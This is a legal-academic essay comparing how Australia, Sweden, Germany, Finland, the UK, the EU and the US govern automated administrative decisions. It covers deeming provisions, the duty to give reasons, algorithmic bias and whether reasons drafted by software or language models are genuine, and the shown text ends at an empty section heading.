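A legislature can solve this problem with a deeming provision, a rule that treats something as true for legal purposes whether or not it is. Kerr mentioned one in Australia's business names legislation that treats a computer program's decision as the agency's. By 2024, Australian statutes contained 46 provisions that let computers make decisions, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a University of Technology Sydney submission to a Senate committee. Parliament had added them one at a time, often without safeguards.

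The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australian bills, advises in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. The office's earlier guidance, *Automated decision making* (2025), warns that Senate committees will check whether a system might fetter discretion by applying fixed criteria to cases that need individual attention.

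The most ambitious recent example is in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for Australians with disabilities. The agency that runs it processes more than 660,000 claims a day. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes new rules under which the agency's chief executive may arrange for software to make certain decisions. The software may exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgement or form a "state of mind", as when a statute requires the chief executive to be "satisfied" of something. The law treats the software's action "for all purposes" as the chief executive's.

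The software has to follow a published procedure, which limits what can be automated. In that procedure, the chief executive lists circumstances in which the answer must always be yes, and others in which it must always be no. A computer must be able to establish each circumstance objectively, and any case that fits neither list goes to a person. The department's example of a claim that could be automated is a routine one for cheap equipment that is on an approved list and matches the person's existing plan.

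A court might say that a decision-maker who "must always" decide a certain way has a fettered discretion. Parliament has allowed this here for cases that the chief executive considers clear enough to settle in advance. The department can therefore maintain that no software makes a "truly discretionary" decision, although the law says that software may exercise discretion. Whether the department is right depends on how well the chief executive draws up the lists. A list that treated certain diagnoses as never "serious" would be objective and easy for a computer to apply, but it would repeat the mistake in Parent A's case.

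Brennan and colleagues said that the express authority to automate discretionary decisions was, as far as they knew, unprecedented in Australian law. They argued that people should generally keep discretion, except where automating it clearly benefits the person affected. Santow and Sacher warned in an article for their university, UTS (2026), that the bill would let software decide who gets into the scheme and what support they need. The provisions listed in the bill were narrower, dealing mainly with claims, payments and the grouping of supports, so the critics were not right about what it would automate at the start. But they were right about how far the power could reach, because the minister may add provisions by regulation, subject to parliamentary scrutiny. The department was already considering automated checks of applicants' age and residency.

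The chief executive may also replace an automated decision that is not "correct or preferable", with effect from as early as the date of the original. The department presents this power as a protection for people with disabilities, and often it will be one, but as the department describes it, the power is not limited to changes that help them. Someone in Pintarich's position would have a real decision to rely on, but the chief executive might still be able to replace it after the money was spent. The deeming rule might not apply to a letter like Celantano's, which an official produced using a template, because the rule covers only action that software takes under a formal arrangement.

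The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists the government's late changes to the bill, and none of them concerns automation. The bill became law in August 2026, and the Federal Register of Legislation lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) as in force.

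Australia still has no general law on automated decisions. A royal commission recommended one in July 2023, after its inquiry into Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. On 7 September 2026 an independent member of parliament introduced a bill to create such a law, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The bill would keep discretionary judgements away from software, with exceptions, according to a bill-tracking website's summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The government was unlikely to support it because the Attorney-General's Department was still consulting on its own framework, according to an article in Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

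### General permission in Sweden, a limit in Germany

Section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2018, allows a decision to be made by one official, by several together, or automatically. An agency therefore doesn't need separate permission to automate in every statute it applies. The section makes no exception for discretionary decisions. An agency must still investigate each case properly and apply the law correctly, however, and those duties may prevent it from lawfully automating a difficult decision.

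This permission still left a gap for Swedish municipalities, which act through elected committees. The Local Government Act let the committees delegate decisions to colleagues and employees but did not mention software. This was a practical example of Sales's second step, because a power to delegate to people did not clearly extend to a machine. Parliament had to amend the Act in 2022 so that municipalities could automate more of their decisions.

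Germany is stricter. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, added in 2017, allows a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". An authority has discretion when it can choose what to do once the legal conditions are met, for instance when a statute provides that it "may" grant a licence. It has a margin of assessment when courts accept, within limits, its own evaluation of whether those conditions are met, as they often do with examination marks.

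Section 35a would not clearly protect Parent A by forbidding software to decide whether an illness is "serious". That decision takes judgement, but in German law a vague word does not by itself create a margin of assessment. Courts normally decide for themselves what such a word means and whether the facts fit it. The section separates decisions that courts review fully from those in which they leave the authority some freedom, and a decision that courts review fully can still be a hard one.

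A separate rule for German social benefits, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, would suit Parent A better. It allows full automation if there is no reason for an official to deal with the individual case. The authority must also take account of relevant facts that the applicant provides and the automated procedure would otherwise miss, such as a new diagnosis reported in a letter. In effect, the authority must keep listening, as the House of Lords required in *British Oxygen*, but here the duty applies whether or not the authority has discretion.

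### Finland looks for the official

The Finnish debate began instead with the difficulty of applying the constitution's rule on official responsibility when no official acted in the individual case. Under section 118, officials are responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts. If an official's unlawful act violates a person's rights or causes them a loss, that person may ask for the official to be punished and for compensation.

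The Finnish Tax Administration had been automating decisions on a large scale for years when the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman, Maija Sakslin, examined the practice in 2019. She found that it lacked a sufficiently precise basis in legislation and that it was unclear how officials were accountable for the automated decisions. The Tax Administration could answer an appeal as an institution, but this did not satisfy the Finnish constitution, which makes officials personally responsible.

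Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which reviews bills because Finland has no constitutional court, raised similar objections in 2018 and 2019 to a bill that would have let the immigration service automate decisions. It wanted clear rules on officials' responsibility and called for general legislation instead of piecemeal permissions. The government dropped the automation provisions from the bill.

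The general legislation came into force in May 2023, as amendments to the Administrative Procedure Act and the Act on Information Management in Public Administration. An authority may automate a decision if the matter needs no case-by-case judgement, or if a person has already decided the parts that need it. People must also write the software's rules in advance, based on the applicable law. This excludes a system that learns its own criteria from old decisions, as the software in Parent A's case did.

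Under these rules, an official would have to assess whether the child's illness was serious. Software could then check the remaining conditions and issue the decision. This reverses the usual order of a hybrid decision, in which the official takes the final step.

The authority must also formally decide to use the automated procedure and document who is responsible for it. Officials then answer for their own conduct, such as writing a rule, approving the procedure or failing to correct a known fault. Similarly, Brennan and colleagues wanted the NDIS legislation to state which officers are legally responsible. Australia's deeming rule treats every automated decision as made by a single chief executive. That works for an appeal, but the chief executive cannot have known about each of several hundred thousand claims a day, and a criminal court could hardly convict someone of carelessness in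 a decision they made only by legal fiction.

Under the Finnish solution, no one is responsible for an individual decision in quite the way a caseworker is. An official who approved a sound rule in 2023 has done nothing wrong if medicine changes in 2026. Someone else may have had the job of checking the rule since then, and that person can be asked why it stayed the same. Thompson proposed much the same for the municipality's old list of diagnoses, which involved no software.

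## Is the citizen owed the same reasons when an algorithm was used?

Even if the municipality has legal authority to use its software, it still has to tell Parent A why it refused the application. If a program did most of the work on the decision, does the municipality also have to explain how the program reached its result?

Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019) argue in *What's in the Box?* that a machine's part in a decision makes no difference to the reasons an authority owes. This is one half of the claim of unchanged responsibility, and they defend it using the example of Parent A, which comes from their work.

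### What reasons are for

The duty to give reasons is an authority's legal duty to state the facts and law behind a decision. According to Olsen and colleagues, it grew out of the right to challenge decisions in court. Without reasons, Parent A would have to guess what to argue, and a judge would have little to examine. The duty also improves decisions, because an official who must write down how the facts fit the statute is more likely to notice when they don't. People may also accept a refusal more readily if they can see that it is lawful.

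*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) emphasises two further purposes of giving reasons. It shows respect for the person, who can criticise the reasons publicly even when no appeal is possible. It also restrains officials, who are under social pressure to decide properly when they must justify themselves to others.

This pressure does not act on software. If a program writes the letter, Parent A may receive reasons as clear as a caseworker's, but perhaps nobody in the office has had to work out whether those reasons are good. The municipality could then formally fulfil its duty to give reasons and still lose part of the duty's benefit.

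### What the law requires in Europe and the United States

Most European legal systems have some version of the duty. The table gives the main rules as Olsen and colleagues described them in 2019.

| Legal system | When an authority must give reasons | What the reasons must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Generally, under the Act on Public Administration | The specific legal provision, the facts that weighed heavily and, where there is discretion, the main considerations behind it |
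| Germany | For every written or electronic decision, with some exceptions | The essential facts and law and, where there is discretion, the standard the authority uses in similar cases |
| France | Generally for unfavourable decisions about individuals | A written account of the law and the facts |
| England | When a statute requires it or fairness demands it | Enough for a meaningful appeal |
| European Union | For legal acts, including administrative decisions | The "considerations of fact and law which determined the decision" |

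Danish authorities may use standard phrases, but they must connect them to the individual case. In one case, a municipality stopped compensating a sick man for lost pay, citing only a new statement from his doctor. The Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman criticised the municipality for not explaining how the new statement differed from the earlier one or why the difference led to a refusal. In another case, a couple with cerebral palsy applied for artificial insemination and was refused without explanation. The Ombudsman held that the authority should have mentioned the disease and its effect on their ability to care for a child.

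One of the German exceptions conflicts with a single standard. An authority may leave out reasons when it issues decisions in large numbers or using automatic equipment, so it sometimes owes less because a machine took part. However, decisions that depend on individual circumstances, such as those on asylum, still need reasons, and Parent A's refusal presumably would too. Olsen and colleagues agree with critics of the exception, since software can add at least standard reasons at no extra cost.

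English law has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes impose one, and judges have increasingly required reasons as a matter of fairness. In *Doody* (1993), a case about prisoners serving life sentences, the House of Lords accepted that the circumstances may create a duty even when no statute mentions it. In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), the UK Supreme Court said that where reasons are due, the content of the duty "should not in principle turn on differences in the procedures" that led to the decision. Olsen and colleagues rely on this sentence, but it supports their view only by analogy, because the judges had different kinds of planning procedure in mind, not people and software.

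How much an authority must explain also depends on what is at stake. German and EU law require fuller reasons when the authority has more discretion. In England, the effect on the person matters a good deal. Rebecca Williams (2021), in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, cites *Bourgass* (2015), where the Supreme Court held that prisoners must be told the substance of the case against them, and that general statements about their behaviour or risk are not enough. Parent A should get a fairly full explanation by either measure, because "serious" leaves room for judgement and the family may depend on the money.

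The comparable American rule comes partly from the Constitution. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about people losing welfare payments, the US Supreme Court held that the decision-maker should state the reasons for a decision and the evidence behind it. Coglianese and Lehr (2019) write in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* that federal agencies must also show a rational connection between the facts they found and the choice they made, or a court may strike down the decision as "arbitrary and capricious".

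None of these rules was written with machine learning in mind. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, concludes that the EU duty to give reasons is a useful starting point but leaves several points unclear. Separate rights to an explanation now apply to some decisions involving a machine. The right in the AI Act, which *Record Sufficiency* (2026) quotes, covers the "role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure".

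### The argument for one standard

The argument of Olsen, Slosser and their co-authors has five steps:

1. The duty to give reasons exists so that people can understand decisions and contest them.
2. To do that, people need a legal explanation, which justifies a decision by connecting the facts of the case to the legal rule.
3. The law has never asked officials for a causal explanation, an account of the process in their brains that produced the decision.
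4. An algorithm's weights, the numbers that set how much each piece of information counts, are the machine's equivalent of that process. An authority therefore does not owe those either.
5. The standard for reasons stays the same, and the authority remains fully responsible for the decision.

There is wide agreement that the duty to give reasons is meant to let citizens understand a decision so that they can contest it. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025), which is about writing laws as computer code, takes this view. Some people who build legal software also see a need for a specifically legal explanation. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that explaining a model's behaviour is not enough, because a legal answer has to rest on official acts that give it legal force.

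To show why the weights don't matter, Olsen and colleagues compare the official who signs a machine's draft to a professional translator who starts from Google Translate. The translation should be judged by whether it is a good text, and the program's algorithm being secret does not make it any worse.

"Fully responsible" in the last step has to mean attribution and answerability, in that the authority still issues the decision and has to defend it in ordinary language. The argument does not settle who is liable or to blame for a mistake.

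The argument is also stricter on authorities than it may seem. If the municipality cannot connect Parent A's facts to the statute, it has failed in its duty, however complex its software is. Officials would have to find a proper reason themselves or withdraw the refusal.

The comparison with brains is the weakest step. A caseworker's file contains the adviser's half page, notes on earlier cases and perhaps an email or two, and a court can compare these with the reasons in the letter, even though the file has no record of the caseworker's brain activity. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on US law, argues that when an advanced AI system makes a decision, its reasons exist, if anywhere, in patterns of activity that people cannot yet interpret, and that agencies therefore need a new kind of record. A municipality that replaces the caseworker with software loses the notes unless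 it finds something to put in their place.

The two kinds of explanation can also coincide. Olsen and colleagues describe a decision tree, a simple program that first checks whether the illness is on a list. If the list doesn't settle the matter, the program checks for a letter from a doctor or hospital stating that the illness is critical. Explaining how that program reached its answer comes close to giving a legal explanation. A neural network, by contrast, combines thousands of weights or more to produce its answer, and none of them need correspond to any condition in the statute.

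### Two letters to Parent A

The municipality could explain the same refusal in two ways. Both letters are invented, and the section number is the one in the Danish Act in 2019. The first gives a legal explanation:

> We refuse your application for compensation for lost earnings. Section 42(1) of the Act on Social Services covers parents who care at home for a child with a serious illness. According to the hospital's letter of 4 March, your child has two or three attacks a month and recovers within a day. Our list of qualifying diagnoses includes this illness only when attacks happen every week. We therefore do not consider it serious. You can appeal to the National Board of Appeal.

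The second gives a causal explanation:

> A computer program turned your application into 212 numbers and combined them using weights learned from 9,400 earlier decisions. Your score was 0.31, and the program recommends refusal for any score below 0.50. The code for your child's diagnosis lowered your score by 0.24.

Parent A could respond to the first letter by arguing that the attacks have become more frequent since March, or that "serious" in the statute doesn't depend on how often attacks happen. A doctor could also show that the list is out of date, which it is. An appeal body can decide each of these points. The refusal is still wrong, but the letter makes the mistake fairly easy to find.

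Parent A could also appeal after receiving the second letter, but would hardly know what to write, because no legal rule determines whether the diagnosis should have lowered the score by 0.24 or by 0.15. A description of blood flow in the caseworker's brain would be similarly unhelpful for an appeal. The letter doesn't mention the statute, so it would also fail the Danish requirements.

The causal letter does have some value. If the hospital had entered the wrong diagnosis code, Parent A might discover it from the letter's last sentence. But the municipality could correct such a mistake by showing Parent A the data it used, without revealing the model's weights.

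### Letting officials and software compete

If software writes letters of the first kind, someone has to keep checking that they are good. Olsen and colleagues worry especially about software that learns from past decisions. An authority that trains the software only once will still be repeating old practice years later. If it keeps retraining the software on decisions the software drafted, the software will mostly learn from its own output.

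The first proposal is to divide the cases at random. Software might draft 80 per cent of the decisions and caseworkers the rest. An official finalises and signs every decision, and all final decisions go back into the training data. Caseworkers who write from scratch can respond to changes in medicine or society, and the software's drafts should gradually come to reflect these changes.

Because the split is random, the municipality could also fairly compare the caseworkers' proposals with the software's. Suppose caseworkers have learned about the new diagnosis and propose approval for every child with the illness, while the software proposes refusal for every one. With enough cases, someone who compared the two groups would almost certainly notice the difference.

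Retraining alone might not fix the problem. If 100 such cases come in and the officials sign every draft they receive, the new training data will contain about 80 refusals and 20 approvals. Software that learns from the majority will keep proposing refusals. The method depends on officials correcting the drafts, or on the municipality giving more weight to decisions that people wrote.

A split also helps little when both groups make the same mistake. In the manual version of Parent A's case, the caseworker relied on the old precedents as well. Olsen and colleagues hope that caseworkers will be more attentive if they know the software learns from them, which is plausible but unproven. For a rare illness, there may be too few cases to show anything. If ten come in each year, caseworkers will draft about two.

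The second proposal is the "administrative Turing test". In the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In the administrative version, a caseworker and a program each draft a decision in perhaps 10 per cent of cases. A senior official receives both drafts without knowing who wrote which, chooses the more convincing one and finalises it. The final decision then becomes training data.

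This would expose drafts that cite the wrong provision, ignore the hospital's letter or never connect the facts with the law. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that language models attempting the exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal tended to cite irrelevant or even non-existent provisions. More recent models may do this less, but an experienced official can catch this sort of error.

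The test also makes rubber-stamping harder. An official who doesn't know which draft came from the machine cannot simply trust the machine, and if one draft approves the claim and the other refuses it, the official has to think about which is right. But only some cases get two drafts, and in the remaining 90 per cent the official may go back to rubber-stamping the machine's work.

A convincing draft can still be wrong. If both drafts use the old list of diagnoses, the head of office will choose between two well-written refusals that contain the same error. The head of office also sees only one pair of drafts at a time, and one pair is not enough to tell whether the software treats a group of applicants worse.

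Both ideas are still at the proposal stage. Slosser, Olsen and Hildebrandt restated the test three years later in Verfassungsblog's *Thoughts on the Black Box* (2022), and neither text reports a trial. A municipality could run a trial quite cheaply on closed cases and have independent experts judge the chosen drafts, which would at least show whether the more convincing draft is usually the more correct one.

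In the later article, they also acknowledge several limits. The method suits large numbers of similar cases with written files and useful precedents, but harder cases may need more. People may distrust a machine's letter even if it matches a caseworker's word for word. Taking today's human reasons as the standard may also discourage authorities from giving better ones.

The last problem seems to me the most serious in legal practice, because the article says that a rejected applicant usually gets a "boilerplate text" with the rules and a vague statement that the information did not fit the criteria. A program could imitate that perfectly and be indistinguishable from a caseworker, but it would not satisfy the Ombudsman who criticised the municipality for merely mentioning a doctor's statement. A machine should therefore be held to what the law requires of officials, which is often more than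 they write.

### Is it enough to show that the system works?

Coglianese and Lehr think that authorities need not explain every calculation. They distinguish "fishbowl transparency", which lets the public see what government is doing, from "reasoned transparency", which requires government to explain why. Machine learning mainly challenges the second kind, but they conclude that an agency can meet the US legal requirements by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning.

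On one view, explaining a decision about an individual means disclosing what the algorithm predicts, what goal it is designed to achieve, the data about the person, how often the algorithm is wrong on test cases, and evidence that it ran correctly. Similarly, an inspector who fines a restaurant for storing food at the wrong temperature need only show that the thermometer is accurate and was used properly.

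American courts often accept this kind of justification. In *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011), the state challenged a federal decision to list Cook Inlet's beluga whales as endangered based on a statistical forecast of their decline. The court upheld the decision, noting that independent scientists had reviewed the model and that Alaska had not proposed a better method. It did not ask why the model performed well. The case involved traditional statistics, but Coglianese and Lehr expect judges to treat machine learning similarly. They argue that courts do not look into officials' minds, so they should have little trouble accepting that they cannot see inside an algorithm.

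For Parent A, a report on the system's reliability would be a poor substitute for the first letter. It might show that the software gives the correct answer in 96 per cent of test cases. But if the test cases are the municipality's own earlier decisions, software that repeats the outdated diagnosis will score very well. Whether an illness is "serious" is also partly a legal judgement, so it can't be checked the way a temperature can be checked with a second thermometer, and Parent A wants to dispute that judgement.

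Such a report is also unlikely to always be enough in the United States, because *Goldberg* calls for the reasons for the particular determination. Coglianese and Lehr are right that these reasons need not amount to a formal opinion, but an error rate is arguably not a reason for refusing a particular person's claim. Their position is more persuasive for the whale example, where the agency made one general forecast, than for a decision about an individual's benefits.

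Williams is less confident that existing law can stay as it is. She thinks it highly likely that an authority could not use a system that is too much of a "black box" where English law entitles people to know at least the gist of the case against them. She cites a dispute from Houston, Texas, where a school district could dismiss teachers because of scores from a private company's secret algorithm. In 2017 a federal court refused to throw out the teachers' claim because they had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of the scores. The case then settled, and the district stopped using the scores.

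Coglianese and Lehr read the same ruling more narrowly. The court only allowed the claim to go to trial, they argue, and the district might still have won by disclosing enough information without revealing the company's trade secrets. They are right about the procedure. But they also say that people must have a fair opportunity to correct errors, and the teachers could not check their own scores.

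English courts ask whether an official took account of everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. Williams's larger point is that machine learning finds statistical patterns whether or not they have anything to do with the legal question. In her example, survey data showed that HP Sauce was the favourite brand of people who voted for Brexit. If a decision depended on how people had voted, software might predict their votes quite well from their preference for the sauce. No official could give that preference as a reason, however accurate the prediction, and the law has no clear rule for dealing with such correlations.

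Automation can also make reasons easier to examine. Someone has to define "serious" before a programmer can write a rule for it, whereas a caseworker may never have put its meaning into words. Williams expects courts to find more to review in such systems and to defer less to the authority. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) argues that courts can review much of an automated process without an explanation of how the model works internally, for example by asking whether the authority used irrelevant information to train the model.

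### When a forbidden factor drives the score

Suppose Parent A is a father. Caseworkers used to approve fewer claims from fathers, and the software has learned to give fathers lower scores. His case is borderline, so a lawyer could honestly defend either an approval or a refusal. His low score leads the caseworker to draft a refusal, and the head of office signs the first letter, with its hospital report and list of diagnoses.

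A mother with an identical file gets a higher score and an approval, along with an equally sensible explanation of why the illness is serious. Neither letter mentions sex. If the law does not allow sex to count here, the father's refusal is unlawful, but he cannot find that out from his letter.

Olsen and colleagues know about this danger, and write that software may pick up features that are not legally valid grounds, such as gender, income or even the punctuation in the case notes. They reply that bad data is a problem with human officials too, and that a requirement to connect facts with law can help to expose bias. The requirement can expose bias when the connection is weak, but not when the legal explanation is good and the forbidden factor only decided which of two good explanations the applicant received.

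A prejudiced caseworker could cause the same harm, and no court would order a brain scan. But courts do ask what moved an official. They look at emails, listen to testimony and compare how the official treated other people, as the American court did with the spreadsheets that led to the humanities grants being cancelled. This is causal evidence about considerations and motives rather than brain cells. The argument for one standard moves too quickly from "nobody asks about neurons" to "nobody needs to know what caused the decision". Even the duty to give reasons is phrased in causal terms. EU law requires the considerations that "determined" the decision, and Olsen and colleagues themselves write that Danish reasons must truthfully state the grounds that "led to" it. Whether a machine's stated reasons can be the true ones is a separate difficulty.

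Asking which information changed the result is the software equivalent of asking about motive. A list of weights rarely shows this by itself. The municipality could take the father's file, change "father" to "mother", and run the program again. If the score rises, he has strong evidence that his sex affected the result. Software can also use substitutes for sex, such as a part-time job, so the municipality should also compare results for mothers and fathers across many similar files.

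An English case shows that an authority may have to check its software for bias even if nobody has proved discrimination. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered a police force in South Wales that used facial recognition to look for wanted people in crowds. As Williams recounts, 34 per cent of the alerts for men were correct but only 18 per cent of those for women, partly because the software kept matching women in the crowd with the same two people. The company would not disclose details of its training data. The court held that the police had failed in their statutory equality duty because they had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased, though it did not find that it was. Having officers check each match before anyone acted on it did not make up for this failure.

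Coglianese and Lehr set discrimination aside in a footnote, reasoning that the rights involved, not the difficulty of understanding the algorithm, would trigger any stricter legal test. They are right about the test, but a person has to know that a forbidden factor was used before invoking the test, and an opaque system makes that harder to know.

So the father is owed the same kind of letter as before, and adding the weights would not improve it. He also needs the municipality to find out whether his sex affected the score, and to tell him or the court if it did. He may have to use another legal route to get that information. *The Right to Transparency in Public Governance* (Olsen, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023) later treated the transparency of public algorithms as a matter of freedom of information, which is legally separate from the duty to give reasons.

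Williams argues that authorities have a stronger duty to look for bias in software than in people because they can measure it more accurately in software. This seems right, since the municipality can run the father's file through the program again with the parent listed as the mother, while a caseworker cannot forget the file and decide it afresh.

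## Can reasons drafted by a machine, or after it, be the real reasons?

Suppose the municipality's software recommends refusing Parent A's application because Parent A works part-time, which has nothing to do with the child's illness. The caseworker has to give a reason, so she searches the hospital's letter, finds that the attacks do not happen every week, and refuses the application on that ground. Her letter connects the facts with the statute, and a court might well accept it. But the frequency of the attacks played no part in the refusal, since she would have looked for another ground if they had happened every week.

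A letter can justify a decision even though nobody acted on the justification. This threatens the argument for holding people and machines to one standard of reasons, because that standard is whether the letter justifies the decision. A rough test of whether a reason is real is to change the fact it rests on and see whether the decision changes.

### Why courts distrust late reasons

Officials gave this kind of reason long before they had software. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. The Secretary of Commerce said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. The Court accepted that he had the power to ask the question, but the evidence showed that he had wanted it from the start and that his staff had then looked for another department to request it. The Court found the explanation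 contrived and sent the matter back. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions" (quoted in Sarid and Ben-Zvi, 2023, *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*).

English judges are similarly suspicious of reasons given late. Sales explains that even an official acting in good faith may shape new reasons to answer the challenger's arguments. If Parent A proved that the list of diagnoses was out of date, the municipality might then say that care at home had never been necessary. An authority that had to give reasons at the time of its decision therefore cannot ordinarily add to them or change them later, particularly if no record from that time supports the new version.

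The rule has exceptions. When an authority gave no reasons at first, courts have sometimes considered an explanation in its later letters. They have also refused a remedy when adequate reasons arrived before the hearing, because ordering the authority to give them again would achieve nothing. Sales thinks courts should in principle be more open to later reasons for automated decisions, because producing reasons at the time of the decision would often sacrifice the speed that made the system attractive. But he wants judges to examine such reasons carefully, especially when the official responsible for the system cannot explain its result.

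The argument about speed is weaker for language models, which can write a page of reasons in seconds. That speed also makes late reasons more suspect, because an official could ask for ten justifications and pick the best one. Checking whether the late explanation relies on a record is more useful. If the municipality saved the application, the software's output and the caseworker's notes, it can reconstruct what happened instead of composing an explanation for the hearing.

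Early reasons are not necessarily genuine either, as ChatGPT's rationales for the humanities grants showed.

### When an official has to explain a score

Sarid and Ben-Zvi use a distinction from philosophy to explain what the law requires. A motivating reason is a consideration that a person believes favours an action and acts on. Someone who cannot digest lactose may refuse a piece of cake because they mistakenly believe it contains milk. The milk is their motivating reason, even though the cake contains none.

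They argue that administrative law requires motivating reasons. This explains why a respectable justification was not enough to uphold the Secretary of Commerce's decision. Parent A is owed a legal explanation that somebody actually acted on.

A caseworker who sees an uninterpretable score can still give real reasons for her decision. If she reads the file, concludes that the illness is not serious and would have refused even without the score, the reasons in her letter are real. If she simply followed the score, her motivating reason was that the software recommended refusal. An honest letter would say so, but it would be almost useless to Parent A, so the caseworker has an incentive to write a different one.

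The municipality might instead explain how it designed and tested the software. Sarid and Ben-Zvi compare this to an administrator who refuses someone a benefit and, when asked why, explains only who appointed her, under which law, and how carefully she avoids bias. All of that may be true, but the applicant has learned nothing about their own case. Sarid and Ben-Zvi's argument about agency is that people can understand and assess reasons, so an authority that uses force against them without giving reasons treats them as objects to be sorted. They accept that the benefits of accurate predictions may outweigh this objection, but they insist that accuracy doesn't remove it.

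The sociologist Max Weber described modern life as "disenchanted" because people believe they could find out how the forces that govern them work if they wanted to. Sarid and Ben-Zvi also fear that enough inscrutable decisions would destroy that belief, even among people whose own applications succeed. They present this as a danger, not a forecast, and admit that it would be hard to identify when this happens.

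Their objection applies only to predictions that nobody can check independently when the decision is made, such as whether a defendant will reoffend on bail. But a caseworker can read the hospital's letter and decide whether the illness is serious. The municipality can therefore avoid the problem in Parent A's case only if the caseworker does much of the work that the score was supposed to save.

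### When a language model explains a decision already made

Now suppose a language model writes the letter after the decision has been made. Whether the letter's reasons can be the real ones depends on who or what made the decision.

When a program makes a decision by applying fixed rules, there is a correct answer to why it decided as it did. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested whether 20 language models could find that answer. The models wrote 141,750 explanations across seven rule systems, including American rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one example, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B, a small model, mentioned only the assets. Its explanation was true and cited the right regulation, but if the family had reduced its assets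 and reapplied, it would still have been refused because of the home.

Where a request failed on several grounds and the model stated at least one of them completely, 37 per cent of the explanations still did not mention enough facts for the person to reverse the refusal by changing them. But the five leading commercial models named enough facts in 92 to 99 per cent of refusals with several grounds. Arunkumar V recommends building the explanation from the decision rules themselves. The rules program could list every ground, and the language model could put the list into plain words.

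The housing example also shows a weakness in the rough test. The family's assets were a real reason for the refusal, even though removing them would not have changed the result. When a second ground might have been enough on its own, a fair test has to set that ground aside as well.

If an official made the decision and left notes, the model's job is much like a typist's, and the letter can state the official's actual grounds. If the official instead gives the model only the file and the word "refuse", the model will write the best case it can for refusal, using reasons nobody has yet acted on. The official could read the draft, find it convincing and adopt its reasons, but they become the real reasons only if the official would have changed the outcome had the draft been unconvincing. Otherwise, the official is giving reasons that did not decide the outcome, as the Secretary of Commerce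 did.

If an uninterpretable score determined the outcome, the model drafting the reasons has no official's view to report, so it can only produce a plausible ground for the decision.

### When a language model decides and explains at once

In Nevada, the state employment department planned to use a Google service in disputes about unemployment benefits. The service would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommend a result and supply the analysis. A human referee would then sign or revise the ruling. The department expected the work to take five minutes instead of three hours.

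In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, a post on the Australian Public Law blog, the law professor Frank Pasquale (2025) uses this plan to argue that thinking about a case may be a duty an official cannot delegate. He relies on *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a dispute about whether to protect a site sacred to Aboriginal women from development. The statute required a minister to consider what people had written to him about the site, and the Federal Court of Australia held that he had not done so by relying on a summary. Justice Burchett accepted that staff could help the minister find out what the documents contained, but held that the minister had to "apply his own mind" to them. Justice Kiefel reasoned that a minister who reads only a summary considers someone else's view of the documents.

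Pasquale therefore rejects the comparison between the Nevada tool and a clerk who drafts for a judge. He adds that a clerk reasons about the world and can understand what a refusal would do to someone, whereas a language model only predicts the next piece of text. He makes an exception for simple, low-stakes matters, such as a fishing licence, if a person is available to hear an appeal.

The point about *Tickner* is the more persuasive of the two, but it isn't specific to machines, since a person could have written the minister's summary. A lecture by Sales suggests a reply. Courts have held that officials may take advice without delegating their power, as long as the adviser does not dictate the decision. By the same reasoning, he thinks an official may lawfully use software if the official exercises meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the result, and has considered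 all the relevant data. On this view, the official must think about the decision, but someone or something else may write the reasons. *Tickner* also concerned a statute that required the minister to consider the documents personally, and many benefit statutes impose no such requirement.

Another reply is that some rubber-stamping may be reasonable. Pasquale cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who defends it in certain situations as a way for overworked officials to reach decent decisions without an excessive burden. Samaha also doubts that "thoughtfulness audits", which check whether officials really thought, would work well, because thoughtlessness is hard to define and prove.

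These replies show that a machine-written draft can be lawful, but they don't justify cutting the review to five minutes to save time. In *Carrascalao* (2017), the Australian court found that a minister had had at most 43 minutes to consider two immigration cases with over 700 pages of material, and held that this was too little. In five minutes, a Nevada referee could check that the draft reads well and perhaps confirm a fact or two, but could hardly read the transcript. Mistakes would also be hard to correct, because a court cannot replace the referee's judgement with its own.

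If the referee signs without thinking, the reasons belong to the model or to nobody. The remaining question is whether a model's stated reasons match what produced its recommendation. People are the usual standard of comparison, so how well they explain their own choices also matters.

### How well do people explain themselves?

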